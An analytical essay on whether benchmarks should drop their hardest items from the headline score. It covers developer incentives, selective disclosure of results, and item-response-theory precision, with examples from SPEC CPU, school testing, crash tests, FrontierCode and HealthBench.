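If the evaluator always uses the same published tasks, the developer chooses the model that scores best on them. Truong and colleagues prove that no such fixed set can guarantee the best outcome for society when it leaves out some of the tasks that matter. For any such set, their proof takes a model that doesn't have the top score on the published tasks and adds one uncounted task on which that model excels. If the added task is important enough, society would prefer that model, but the developer has no reason to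 build it. The proof doesn't establish how often real benchmarks resemble this case or how much is lost when they do.

A random draw changes the developer's problem. Suppose the evaluator picks a single task from its set, and the developer doesn't know what is in the set. The developer then chooses the model with the best expected score according to its own beliefs, $\tilde\pi$, about which task might come up. The gap between the best possible model and the one the developer builds is at most

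$$4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi)$$

$B$ is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the probability the developer assigns to each task being tested matches the task's importance to society, the distance is zero and the developer builds the best model for society. The evaluator doesn't need to know every important task to get this result, as long as the developer knows them and thinks the evaluator might test them.

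The same reasoning covers a benchmark that announces that its hard items won't count. Treat the 80 standard items as one task and the 20 hard ones as another, with scores from 0 to 1, and suppose they make up 80% and 20% of what matters to society. A developer who knows that the hard items don't count puts probabilities of 1 and 0 on the two tasks. The total variation distance is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|1-0.8| + |0-0.2|\big) = 0.2$$

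The general limit on the loss is therefore 0.8, which is too loose to be useful. But the developer's model does at least as well as any other on the standard items, so society can lose only on the hard ones. Those carry 20% of the weight, so the loss is at most 0.2. For a user who needs a model mainly for hard work and gives the hard items half the weight, the loss could be as much as 0.5.

These are upper limits. The loss is zero if the model with the best standard score also has the best score on the hard cases. It is large only if the two kinds of work compete for limited effort and the developer has no other reason to care about hard problems.

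By announcing the exclusion, the benchmark's maker also removes the uncertainty about whether hard items count, which in this model gives developers a reason to prepare for them. Truong and colleagues recommend almost the opposite of a published exclusion, saying that the evaluator should withhold which tasks will count so that developers still have a reason to prepare for the uncovered areas.

### What repeated rounds give away

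A score based on one randomly drawn task is very noisy. The evaluator can instead draw $k$ tasks in each round and average their scores, which divides the variance by roughly $k$ when the pool is large. (This $k$ is unrelated to Frankel and Kartik's.) But the developer then learns more from each round about what the evaluator tests.

Truong and colleagues put a limit on the resulting loss. It assumes that the developer starts with accurate beliefs about what matters and then learns from the tasks it sees. After $t$ rounds, with $N$ tasks in existence, the loss is at most

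$$4B \cdot \frac{kt}{kt+N}$$

With 400 tasks and eight drawn per round, the fraction is 17% after ten rounds and 50% after fifty. With one task per round, it is only 11% after fifty rounds, but each round's score is much noisier. When an exclusion is published, developers know from the first day what they would otherwise have learned over many rounds.

The evaluator can slow the decline by changing what it tests. In the model, the evaluator finds areas it has neglected, for instance through users' complaints about failures the benchmark missed, and shifts later rounds towards them. In a simulation of 200 rounds, the loss kept growing when the evaluator made no corrections. With corrections, the loss rose at first and then fell, and faster correction kept it lower.

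The simulation used 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro questions. The researchers sorted the tasks by which of eight skills each seemed to require, and the evaluator knew about only four of those skills. Each simulated model had a fixed budget to divide among all eight, so improving one skill left less for the others. That is a strong assumption, because real developers can add computing power and data, and some kinds of training improve many skills at once. The simulation illustrates the theory but can't show how much real developers neglect.

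Moving hard items into a stress set could be part of such a correction if the maker returned them to the score once enough models could solve them. If the items stay out permanently, developers never regain a reason to prepare for them. Corrections may also be slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year.

### Schools and crash tests

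There still seems to be no published trial of the design on AI developers. A trial would need to give comparable developers the same items, count the hard ones for only half of the developers, and then test every model on new items. The available evidence comes from other kinds of testing and is only analogous, because teachers and car makers face different incentives from AI developers, and none of the cases involved moving the hardest items to an optional set.

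In 1996, Chicago's public schools began to use reading and mathematics scores to decide which pupils could move up a grade and which schools went on probation. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2005) found that scores on the tests that counted rose sharply. Teachers also shifted their attention away from science and social studies, which did not carry these consequences. This matches the worked example, where effort also moves to the parts that count.

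Jacob's results also suggest that schools kept tuning to the test in the subjects that counted. Younger pupils' scores did not improve on a separate, low-stakes state exam, and an analysis of individual questions linked much of the improvement on the high-stakes test to test-specific skills and to pupils trying harder. If AI developers behaved the same way, leaving hard items out of the standard score would reduce work on them without making that score more trustworthy.

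A second Chicago study, *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010), examined rules that judged schools by how many pupils reached a set standard. Pupils near the middle of the range made clear gains in reading and mathematics. The lowest-scoring pupils did not, and the evidence for the highest-scoring ones was mixed. Under these rules, a school gained nothing by raising the score of a pupil who would still fall short, so the hardest cases had in effect stopped counting even though every pupil took the test.

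An AI benchmark can have the same problem even when every item counts. If a hard item gives no partial credit and a developer's model is far from solving it, working on that item won't raise the model's score in the current round. Removing the item then reduces the developer's incentive less than the example of 80 standard and 20 hard items suggests. The removal matters more to a developer whose model is close to solving the item, probably the one with the strongest model.

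Carmakers have neglected an untested side of their cars without any obvious cheating. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, introduced a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened their cars and ratings improved. In 2016 the institute ran the same kind of crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side. Only one performed well enough for the top rating.

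A car's rating accurately reflected the better protection on the driver's side, which the institute had tested, but it was a poor guide to the passenger's side. The two sides look alike, and a manufacturer could have strengthened both in the same way. Closely related abilities can therefore diverge when only one of them counts. The institute later began to rate the passenger's side as well, which it could do because it runs the crashes itself, whereas the maker of an optional stress set has to wait for developers to report their results.

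### The flagged SPEC results

The case closest to AI benchmarks concerns SPEC CPU 2017, the predecessor of the processor test described earlier. *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (ServeTheHome, 2024) reported that SPEC added a warning to more than 2,000 published results in February 2024. All of them had used versions of an Intel compiler with an optimisation aimed at one program, xalancbmk, which converts documents from one format to another. SPEC ruled that the compiler used prior knowledge of the program's code and data, and that the method had little use elsewhere.

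TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* put the number of affected results at more than 2,600. The headline overstates what happened, because SPEC did not delete the results. SPEC (2023) still lists one of them, for an xFusion server, with a note that SPEC will publish no more results using the optimisation and is keeping this one "for historical reference".

The xFusion result is a base result, and the testers didn't run peak. They could follow the base rule on uniform compiler settings and still benefit, because the special treatment was inside the compiler. The rule didn't limit the company that wrote the compiler. A required, standard part of an AI benchmark could be open to gaming in a similar way, since the developer controls the training that happens before anyone chooses settings for the test.

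The optimisation seems to have had a large effect on the program. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared a server that had used the optimisation with one that had newer, faster chips of almost the same design but a compiler without it. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs but markedly slower on xalancbmk, the program that SPEC had named. Because these were two different machines, the comparison can't isolate the compiler's effect exactly.

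ServeTheHome estimated that the optimisation raised overall scores by a single-digit percentage. The overall score is the geometric mean of ten results, so one program would have to run about 63% faster to raise it by 5% on its own ($1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$). A geometric mean limits the gain from targeting one item, but this gain was still big enough to matter when comparing similar chips.

SPEC banned this optimisation rather than removing xalancbmk from the score, so the program stayed in the test and honest improvements on it still counted. The ban required someone to discover the optimisation and show that it was too narrow. Removing the program would have ended the benefit of the optimisation, but it would also have made the other nine programs slightly more attractive targets, because doubling the speed of one program raises the score by 7.2% when there are ten programs and by 8.0%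 when there are nine.

The optimisation seems to have been in Intel's 2022 compiler, and by the time SPEC added the warnings, Intel had already removed it from the version that testers were using for its next generation of chips. SPEC has no independent auditors, so it relies on testers to be honest and on other members to review the results. Removing an item is quicker than investigating a method, which may be the best practical argument for exclusion when a benchmark's maker has few staff.

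For its 2026 suites, SPEC bans benchmark specials, including any method that depends on information obtainable only from a SPEC program before compilation. It also reserves the right to remove programs, change how it calculates scores and republish old results under a new formula. This lets it drop an item after finding a problem, without deciding in advance that a whole class of items shouldn't count. SPEC retired the 2017 suites in November 2026, and the new ones don't include xalancbmk. Madhav and colleagues don't explain why, but they acknowledge the criticism that earlier suites included programs vulnerable to narrow optimisations.

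## Do developers report results that are optional?

Readers learn from an optional stress set only if developers publish their results on it. A well-known argument in economics implies that most developers would publish even without a rule, because readers would assume the worst about those that didn't. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

### How silence can give bad news away

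Suppose four developers have run a stress set, and their models scored 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. Readers know the four scores but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, readers expect 50% from every model.

1. The developer with 80% publishes, because readers would otherwise take its model for an average one.
2. A silent developer must now have 60%, 40% or 20%, so readers expect 40%. The developer with 60% does better by publishing.
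3. Silence now means 40% or 20%, an average of 30%, so the developer with 40% publishes too.
4. Only the developer with 20% is left, and readers can work out its score whether it publishes or not.

Economists call this "unraveling", and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes the same sequence for companies deciding what to tell investors. If unraveling worked for AI benchmarks, readers would lose nothing when a stress set was optional. But it works only if every developer has a result and readers know this, publishing is free, nobody can publish a false score, and readers notice when a score is missing.

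### Why developers can stay silent

When a developer doesn't report an optional result, readers can't tell whether the developer withheld it or never ran the test. The economist Ronald Dye studied a similar problem in 1985, in which some companies have nothing to disclose.

Suppose only half of all developers run the stress set, and whether they do has nothing to do with how good their models are. The untested half would average 50%. Another quarter of developers ran the set and scored 40% or 20%, an average of 30%. If they stay silent, the best guess for any silent developer is

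$$\frac{0.5 \times 50 + 0.25 \times 30}{0.75} \approx 43\%$$

That is more than either of them scored, so both do better by staying silent and passing for untested.

| Share of developers that run the set | Scores they withhold | Best guess for a silent developer | Uncertainty that publication removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | At most the 20% | 20% | 100% |
| 90% | 20% | 29% | 78% |
| 50% | 20% and 40% | 43% | 32% |

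The last column is the share of the variance in scores that readers can explain. If half of the developers ran the set and all of them published their scores, this share would be 50%, but withholding reduces it to 32%. Developers who score 40% start to withhold their scores once fewer than two thirds of developers run the set.

The unraveling can also stop when publishing isn't worth the effort or expense. Suppose publishing a result that will stand up to scrutiny is worthwhile only if it gains a developer more than 15 points of reputation. The developers with 80% and 60% still publish, since they gain 30 and 20 points, but the next one would gain only 10, so it stays silent. Running the test also costs money, a lot of it for items like MirrorCode's largest tasks.

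A developer may also be unsure whether its audience wants a high score, because a strong result on hacking tasks could attract customers but also alarm regulators.

### Results that developers have left out

According to *GardenBench* (2026), earlier research shows that developers can publish the benchmarks on which their models do well and leave weaker results undisclosed. This finding doesn't establish how often they do so.

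Withheld results are rarely visible, but Singh and colleagues could find private variants in Chatbot Arena's own data. To measure what a developer gains by choosing among variants, they entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlapped, so the gap was probably due to chance. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Publishing only the higher score instead of only the lower would have raised a developer's rank by four places in the first case and nine in the second. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

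A published stress-set result could likewise be the best of several attempts. This would be harder for readers to detect than on Chatbot Arena, which collects the votes itself and has a record of every variant. Nobody has such a record for a set that developers run on their own computers.

Missing tasks are not always suspicious. OpenAI's 477-task runs of SWE-bench Verified, which it attributed to infrastructure problems, were not unusual. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI used the same number of tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its systems, for example because their tests need network access. Epoch AI was not launching a model, so its similar trouble makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible. Anthropic later fixed the problems and ran all 500 tasks. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's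 score couldn't have told whether the missing tasks were broken or merely inconvenient.

The same doubt applies to safety testing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological risk with a checklist of what such reports should contain. The reports varied considerably, and some recommended details appeared in none of them. The researchers could not say whether developers hadn't thought of those details or had a practical reason to omit them.

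The scores that developers do publish seem mostly accurate, at least on simple tests. When Epoch AI ran GPQA on leading models released between 2023 and 2025, its results were close to most developers' own figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities separately from nine benchmarks on which leading developers had reported scores and from ten on which they hadn't. If developers had tuned their models to the first group, or reported only flattering results, the first estimates should have been higher. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few benchmarks the study could have missed a modest effect. It also counted a benchmark as reported if a single leading developer had published one score on it, so it couldn't detect a developer skipping a test that its rivals reported.

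### Settings that readers can't see

Developers can publish a score without explaining how they obtained it. Epoch AI looked at four software packages for running GPQA Diamond, a selective 198-question subset of GPQA. Each used different wording for its instructions to the model, and the default temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI ran its own trials with different instructions and temperatures, one open model scored between 74% and 80%. With so few questions, chance could explain that spread.

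Test settings, including the harness, affect scores more when a model works as an agent. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, in which a second model plays the user, depending on which interface testers used to access its model.

The Decoder says such settings are rarely disclosed, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) supports this with figures from a large collection of public results. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, the collection had results from both the developer and an outside tester. The developers' entries included none of the basic details needed to repeat the test, while the outside testers' entries included 16.6% of them on average. Some developers may have published these details somewhere the collection didn't cover. Readers can seldom compare results from two parties, because 98.2% of all 49,865 combinations had results from only one. The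 developer was the only source in 15.1% of cases for agent tests and 0.8% for safety tests.

Marie found that in launch tables from September 2026, Anthropic and Google listed Claude Opus 5 at 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while Meta listed it at 68.3%. OpenAI listed 70.2% for a subset that works without internet access. Scores on a stress set could differ as much for reasons unrelated to ability, so a rule that only requires developers to report a number would leave out much of what readers need.

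### Hard subsets in two launch announcements

There seems to be no published count of how often developers report a benchmark's hard subset, or how often they omit it when their results are weak. The closest work is *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), which collected the benchmarks in five release reports, including those for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and noted subsets such as "Hard". It did this to choose benchmarks to audit, so it kept only those that at least two reports cited. A subset that only one developer reported would have been excluded.

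Two OpenAI announcements, *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra* (September), allow a very small comparison. The table covers three hard subsets.

| Hard subset | GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-6 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode Main (the hardest 100 of 150 tasks) | Not in the announcement | 53.3%, just behind Claude Fable 5 at 53.5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83%, behind Claude Fable 5 at 87.8% | 97.6%, the highest listed |
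| HealthBench Hard | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement |

OpenAI included three of the six possible results, and its model trailed a rival on two of them. It also published some clear losses on whole benchmarks. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, against 80% for Claude Fable 5. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1.

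The missing FrontierCode result fits the suspicion better. In OpenAI's September table, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 47.5% on version 1.1 of FrontierCode Main, six points behind Claude Fable 5. But FrontierCode was only about a month old in July, so OpenAI may not have had a result in time, which is the ambiguity Dye described.

The answer also depends on which documents one checks. For example, both announcements give scores on a related test, HealthBench Professional, but not on HealthBench Hard. Yet LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists a HealthBench Hard score of 33.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and attributes it to a system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) from the June preview. OpenAI had therefore published the result, but in a document that most readers would not check.

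Developers may also leave out good results. OpenAI's September announcement reported GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath's Tier 4, the hardest, but omitted the easier Tiers 1 to 3, presumably because Tier 4 made a better advertisement. GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 89% on Tiers 1 to 3, and GPT-6 Astra probably did at least as well, given its Tier 4 score.

Two announcements from one company can't show how often developers across the industry report optional results. Researchers would need release documents from many developers, along with independent scores for the omitted results to check whether they were worse than the published ones.

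### SPEC's rules for public claims

SPEC can restrict what companies say about its benchmarks because it controls the licence and the trademarks. Its fair-use rules require any public claim based on its 2017 or 2026 processor suites to include the base result, so a company can't advertise only the more flattering peak result. SPEC had no such requirement for the 2006 suites. The current rules still let a company publish an estimated peak result alone if it labels the figure as an estimate.

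SPEC also has rules against hidden settings. A company that publishes a result must give enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. Any SPEC member may ask for the raw files behind a public result, and the tester has ten working days to provide them. The files then become public, even if the tester later decides not to post the result on SPEC's website. Each estimated figure needs a label next to it, and a footnote isn't enough.

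SPEC's general fair-use rules require anyone who compares results to state the basis of the comparison and the date they retrieved the data. One of SPEC's examples of a violation is a claim to the best performance "among industry-leading servers", because readers can't tell which servers that includes. SPEC also has a process for penalising violations.

SPEC's rules don't force a company to publish a bad result. They apply only once the company makes a claim, and SPEC doesn't treat results that stay inside a company as public. A manufacturer can therefore test a processor, dislike the score and keep it private.

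SPEC's optional peak result is usually higher than its base result because peak allows more tuning, so companies have a reason to publish it. SPEC lets them publish base alone, but requires those who publish peak to publish base too. With a stress set, the optional result is the lower one, so under the same rule a developer could publish a headline score of 95% and leave out the 25% its model scored on the hard items. To give readers the protection SPEC does, a benchmark maker would have to require developers who publish the headline score to publish the stress-set result too.

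### Requiring a result without counting it

Reversing the rule in this way would make the stress set required but not counted in the headline score, like GLUE's diagnostic set. The headline score would be as well protected as with an optional set, and readers would see every developer's result. In the example with four possible scores, an optional set that half of the developers ran would remove only 32% of readers' uncertainty about those results.

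A weaker rule would let developers choose whether to run the test but require them to publish every result they have. Singh and colleagues recommend such a publication requirement for Chatbot Arena, with every submitted variant's score staying public permanently. That suits Chatbot Arena because a model has to take part to get a ranking. On an optional stress set, the same requirement could discourage developers from running the test at all.

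When half of developers run the set, a developer that has no idea how its model will do benefits from running it if it may withhold bad results. It can publish an 80% or a 60% and otherwise let readers assume 43%. The score readers attribute to its model then averages about 57%, which is 13 points higher than if it hadn't run the set. If it must publish every result, the average is 50%, which readers would also assume about a model they knew to be untested, so running the set costs money and gains nothing. Developers that expected to do well would still run it, and readers might then start to treat "not tested" as a bad sign, but the publication rule alone doesn't guarantee that.

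Requiring every developer to run the stress set avoids this problem but creates others. Small developers may be unable to afford it. A developer could still run the set many times and publish its best attempt, unless the rules also limit the number of runs or require developers to disclose it. If every developer's results were public, it would also be easier to rank models by the stress set, which would bring back the incentive to game it.

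The benchmark's maker can solve the reporting problem by running the stress set itself, as HELM did with all its scenarios. The maker then knows which models it has tested and how many times, and it can use the same settings for each. But it has to pay for the runs and get access to every model, including those whose developers don't want them tested.

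## How much precision is lost when hard items leave the score?

Even if every developer ran the required items honestly and published the results, a main score without the hard items would measure the strongest models less precisely, because those models get nearly all the standard items right. Item response theory, the branch of statistics that testing organisations use to relate ability to question difficulty, can be used to calculate this loss of precision.

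The Rasch model is the simplest form of this theory. A common extension gives each item another number, $a$, for how sharply it separates abler test-takers from less able ones:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is again the model's ability, and $b$ is the item's difficulty. If $a$ is large, the chance of success $P$ climbs from near zero to near one over a narrow range of ability. If $a$ is 1 for every item, this is the Rasch model.

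### How much one item adds

An item's information measures how much it narrows the estimate of a model's ability. In this theory it is

$$I = a^2P(1-P)$$

and the standard error of the estimate is one over the square root of the total information from all the items:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum I}}$$

$P(1-P)$ is largest when $P$, the model's chance of passing an item, is one half. An evaluator learns little when a model passes an item it had a 95% chance of passing, and just as little when it fails an item it had a 95% chance of failing.

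When $a$ is 1 for every item, an item with a difficulty of 0 has an information value of about 0.045 for a model with an ability of 3. The value rises to 0.25 at a difficulty of 3 and falls back to about 0.045 at a difficulty of 6. For this model, 80 items at difficulty 0 give a standard error of about 0.53, and adding 20 items at difficulty 3 cuts it to 0.34.

The table repeats the calculation for a weaker and a stronger model. Each figure is a standard error, so smaller is better.

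| Model's ability | 80 items at difficulty 0 | The same 80 plus 20 at difficulty 3 | The same 80 plus 20 at difficulty 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 0.95 | 0.44 |

Leaving out the hard items barely reduces precision for the weakest model. The strongest models lose the most precision, and the loss grows as they improve. The figure of 2.25 is only a rough guide, because a model with an ability of 6 would get all 80 easy items right about 82% of the time, and a perfect score puts no upper limit on the estimate of its ability.

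Adding easy items could in principle make up for the missing hard ones. For the model with an ability of 3, replacing the 20 items at difficulty 3 would take about 111 extra items at difficulty 0. That might be reasonable for multiple-choice questions, which are cheap to run, but much less so for software tasks that take an agent hours.

With the same figures, a model with an ability of 3 would solve about 76 of the 80 easy items, and one with an ability of 4 would solve about 79. Of the 20 hard items, at difficulty 3, they would solve about 10 and 15. With only the easy items, the true gap between the models is about as large as its standard error, so the weaker model could easily come out ahead. With the hard items included, the gap is 1.8 times its standard error, which is still not conclusive.

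These results depend on $a$, which sets how sharply an item separates models. If every item separated models twice as sharply, the 80 easy items would give a standard error of 1.13 for the model with an ability of 3, and adding the 20 hard ones would reduce it to 0.22. Sharper items give more information about models with abilities near the item's difficulty but less about models far from it, so a main score made of sharp, easy items measures strong models especially poorly.

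### Which FrontierCode tasks separated the models

FrontierCode's nested sets allow a check on real models, because subtracting one set from another gives each model's score on the easiest, middle and hardest 50 tasks. The launch results that Lu and colleagues published in June 2026 include Claude Opus 4.8, the leader at the time, and Kimi K2.6, the best open model they tested.

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Gap in points | Gap divided by its standard error |
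|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 50 | 86.8% | 79% | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| Middle 50 | 55.2% | 28.2% | 27.0 | 2.8 |
| Hardest 50 (Diamond) | 13.4% | 3.8% | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| All 150 (Extended) | 51.8% | 37% | 14.8 | 3.3 |
| Easiest 100, without Diamond | 71.0% | 53.6% | 17.4 | 2.9 |

The middle tasks separated these two models best, as the theory predicts. Leaving out Diamond, which contains the hardest tasks, would have widened the gap from 14.8 points to 17.4, but it would also have made the score noisier by reducing the number of tasks from 150 to 100. In standard errors, the gap would have shrunk slightly, from 3.3 to 2.9, so Diamond added only a little precision for this pair of models.

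The standard errors are approximate because they are calculated as if every task were an independent pass or fail, whereas Cognition averaged five runs and gave partial credit to solutions that met all the blocking criteria. The approximation seems tolerable on Diamond, where Opus 4.8 passed 14.5% of the time and scored 13.4%, so its score depended mostly on whether it passed.

Subtracting one set's results from another's may also mix reasoning levels, since Lu and colleagues reported each model's best level. Kimi's scores on the two larger sets are reported without decimals, which alone could shift its figure for the easiest 50 tasks by up to 2.5 points. Such errors are too small to erase the 27-point gap on the middle tasks, but the 7.8-point gap on the easiest tasks is less certain.

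A stronger model changes which tasks are useful. The day after FrontierCode's launch, Digital Applied (2026) reported, from Anthropic's system card, that Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on Diamond and 46.3% on Main. Those scores imply 63.3% on the middle 50 tasks, so Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by about 8 points on the middle tasks and 16 on Diamond, the hardest tasks.

Removing Diamond from Main would have cut Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 from 12 points to 8, and from 1.9 standard errors to 0.8. Diamond's 50 tasks added little to the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6, but they provided most of the evidence that Fable 5 was better than Opus 4.8. A benchmark maker who moved Diamond into an optional set after seeing the launch results would have lost that evidence within a day.

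These figures come from a single reasoning level, which probably explains why GPT-5.5 scores 5.7% on Diamond here and 6.3% in Cognition's own results. Opus 4.8 has the same scores in both places, so its comparison with Fable 5 is more reliable. The full calculation can't be repeated for later models using public figures, because Digital Applied gives no scores for Extended and Cognition stopped reporting Diamond in version 1.1.

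### An average near 50% can still separate models badly

An item is most informative when a model has a 50% chance of passing it, but an average score of 50% doesn't guarantee a precise estimate of the model's ability, because that average can come from very different sets of items. If the model has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 items, the standard error is 0.20 (with $a$ equal to 1). If it almost always passes 50 items and almost always fails the other 50, with difficulties three units below and above its ability, the average is still 50% but the standard error is 0.47.

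MirrorCode, the test in which models rebuild whole programs, looks more like the divided set. The Decoder reports that all the tested models reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, while none rebuilt any of the largest. Neither group helps to rank the models, so the differences between Claude Opus 4.7 (56%), GPT-5.5 (44%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (32%) must come almost entirely from the tasks in between. Leaving out the largest tasks would lose almost no precision until a model began to solve some of them.

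FrontierCode 1.1 had a similar weakness in the autumn of 2026. The eight models that Cognition compared scored close together near the middle of the scale, between 43.9% and 54.6%. On version 2.0 they ranged from 17.7% to 45.5%. Most of the extra spread was between the top two models and the rest. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra grew from 1.3 points to 2.7, while the gap between second and third place grew from 3.3 points to 14.2.

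Harder tasks may not be the only reason scores spread out more on version 2.0. That version also added security repairs and performance work, and put more emphasis on "thoroughness", such as fixing the same bug in a part of the code that the instructions don't mention. The ranking changed too, with SWE-2 falling from third on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0. Changing the kinds of work might have caused some of this even if the average difficulty had stayed the same.

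### HealthBench with and without its Hard set

HealthBench's smaller sets give an older comparison. OpenAI published scores for seven models in 2025, and the table lists the models in order of their results on the full set.

| Model | Full set | Consensus | Hard | Full set without Hard (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.8% | 92.8% | 31.6% | 66.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6% | 90.0% | 30.0% | 64.5% |
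| o4-mini | 50.1% | 91.8% | 17.5% | 58.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5% | 82.6% | 10.8% | 50.4% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 91.5% | 7.9% | 50.3% |
| o3-mini | 37.8% | 91.1% | 4.0% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 88.7% | 0.0% | 40.0% |

Six of the seven models score within about four points of each other on Consensus, but range from zero to 31.6% on Hard. The open model gpt-oss-120b ranks second on Hard but fifth on Consensus, behind o3-mini, which scored only 4.0% on Hard. A reader who saw only the Consensus scores would have no reason to expect such a difference.

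But Consensus also has a narrower marking scheme than the full set, and that could bunch the scores even if the conversations were equally difficult.

To leave out only the difficult conversations, one can subtract the 1,000 Hard ones from the full 5,000. For a full score of $F$ and a Hard score of $H$, the score on the other 4,000 is

$$\frac{5F-H}{4}$$

The results are in the table's final column. They have the same order as the full scores and almost the same range, 26.9 points instead of 27.8. Leaving out the Hard set would have made very little difference to the ranking of these models, because they still had plenty of room to improve on the other conversations. (GPT-4o's figure is the least certain. Answers can lose points on HealthBench, so its 0.0% on Hard may be the bottom of the scale rather than its true average.)

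Removing a fifth of the items can reduce precision hardly at all or a great deal, depending on whether the remaining items are still difficult for the models being tested. The seven models here solved a far smaller share of the remaining items than the strongest models would solve of the invented benchmark's 80 standard items.

### Abilities that easy items don't measure

The calculations with item information assume that one number, $\theta$, describes a model at every level of difficulty. If so, a model that does better on the standard items should also do better on the hard ones, apart from chance, and leaving out the hard items only reduces precision. Models A and B in the 100-item example don't fit this assumption well, because A solved more standard items but B solved twice as many hard ones. If that pattern is real, we couldn't detect it by adding standard items, however many we added.

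*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well results on easier items predict results on hard ones. It used LiveCodeBench because that benchmark's easy, medium and hard labels come from the original programming contests and so don't depend on which problems models fail. The data covered 66 models and 1,055 problems, 350 of them hard.

The researchers first estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, then held that estimate fixed when they analyzed the hard problems. Models released from September 2024 onwards, when OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared, did better on the hard problems than their results on the easier problems predicted. The difference was about 0.40 units on the Rasch model's ability scale, even under the researchers' most cautious assumption. For a typical hard problem, that raises the chance of success from 18% to 25%.

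In the invented benchmark, the random error with 80 easy items is 0.53 for a model with an ability of 3. This is larger than the 0.40 error that comes from the easy items measuring something slightly different. Adding items reduces only the random error, so with more than about 140 easy items, the 0.40 would be the larger of the two.

However, most of the apparent special improvement on hard tasks reflects a general rise in ability. In METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete, recent gains seem to have moved towards longer tasks. Meng and colleagues found that a single rising ability largely reproduces this pattern, because models that already pass the short tasks have no room to improve on them. One number therefore describes progress fairly well, and the 0.40 is what remains after allowing for it.

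Their result covers only competitive programming. They chose a benchmark without agents because newer models usually run in newer harnesses, so most agent benchmarks can't show whether a gain on hard tasks came from the model or from the software around it. Most of the newer models had one attempt per problem and older ones had ten, so the newer models' individual results are noisier. The strongest reasoning models, whose hard-item results a reader would most want to know, accounted for most of the effect.

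### When hard items add little or make the estimate worse

In the worked example, all 20 hard items match the strong model's ability and none is faulty. Real hard sets fall short of this in several ways.

Some items are too hard to add much precision. For the model with an ability of 3, 20 items at difficulty 6 reduce the standard error only from 0.53 to 0.47, the same reduction as 20 more easy items would give. Scores near zero are also sensitive to single tasks. Kimi K2.6's 3.8% on Diamond equals about two fully scored tasks out of 50, so one more success, whether through skill, luck or cheating, would raise its score by about half.

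Guessing makes this worse on multiple-choice tests. If a model that doesn't know the answer still has a chance $c$ of picking it, and $P$ now includes those lucky guesses, an item's information (with $a$ equal to 1) becomes

$$I = \frac{1-P}{P}\left(\frac{P-c}{1-c}\right)^2$$

With four options and $c$ equal to 0.25, the item at difficulty 0 loses about a quarter of its information for the model with ability 3, the item at difficulty 3 loses 40%, and the one at difficulty 6 loses almost 90%. A correct answer to a very hard multiple-choice question is usually a lucky guess, so it is weak evidence of ability. Tasks that ask for a program or a proof are much harder to pass by chance.

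Partial credit can recover some information from tasks that every model fails. On MirrorCode, models that failed to rebuild a program exactly still tended to pass at least 90% of its tests, according to The Decoder. For the largest programs, the makers could report the share of tests passed instead of giving every model a zero. This might not separate the models much, since scores that are all above 90% are also close together. A program that passes 95% of its tests may also be useless for its purpose.

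Faulty items do more damage because they add no information and can also bias the estimate. Suppose again that 12 of the 20 hard items are impossible to pass honestly. If the benchmark maker identifies and removes those 12, the other eight still help, and the standard error for the model with an ability of 3 is 0.42.

If the maker doesn't know about the faulty items, the model appears to fail 16 hard items instead of the expected 10. Fitting the Rasch model to its results gives an average ability estimate of about 2.4, below the true value of 3. Combining that bias with the remaining random error gives a typical error of about 0.66, larger than the 0.53 from the easy items alone. In this example, including the hard items makes the estimate worse if nine or more of the 20 are faulty.

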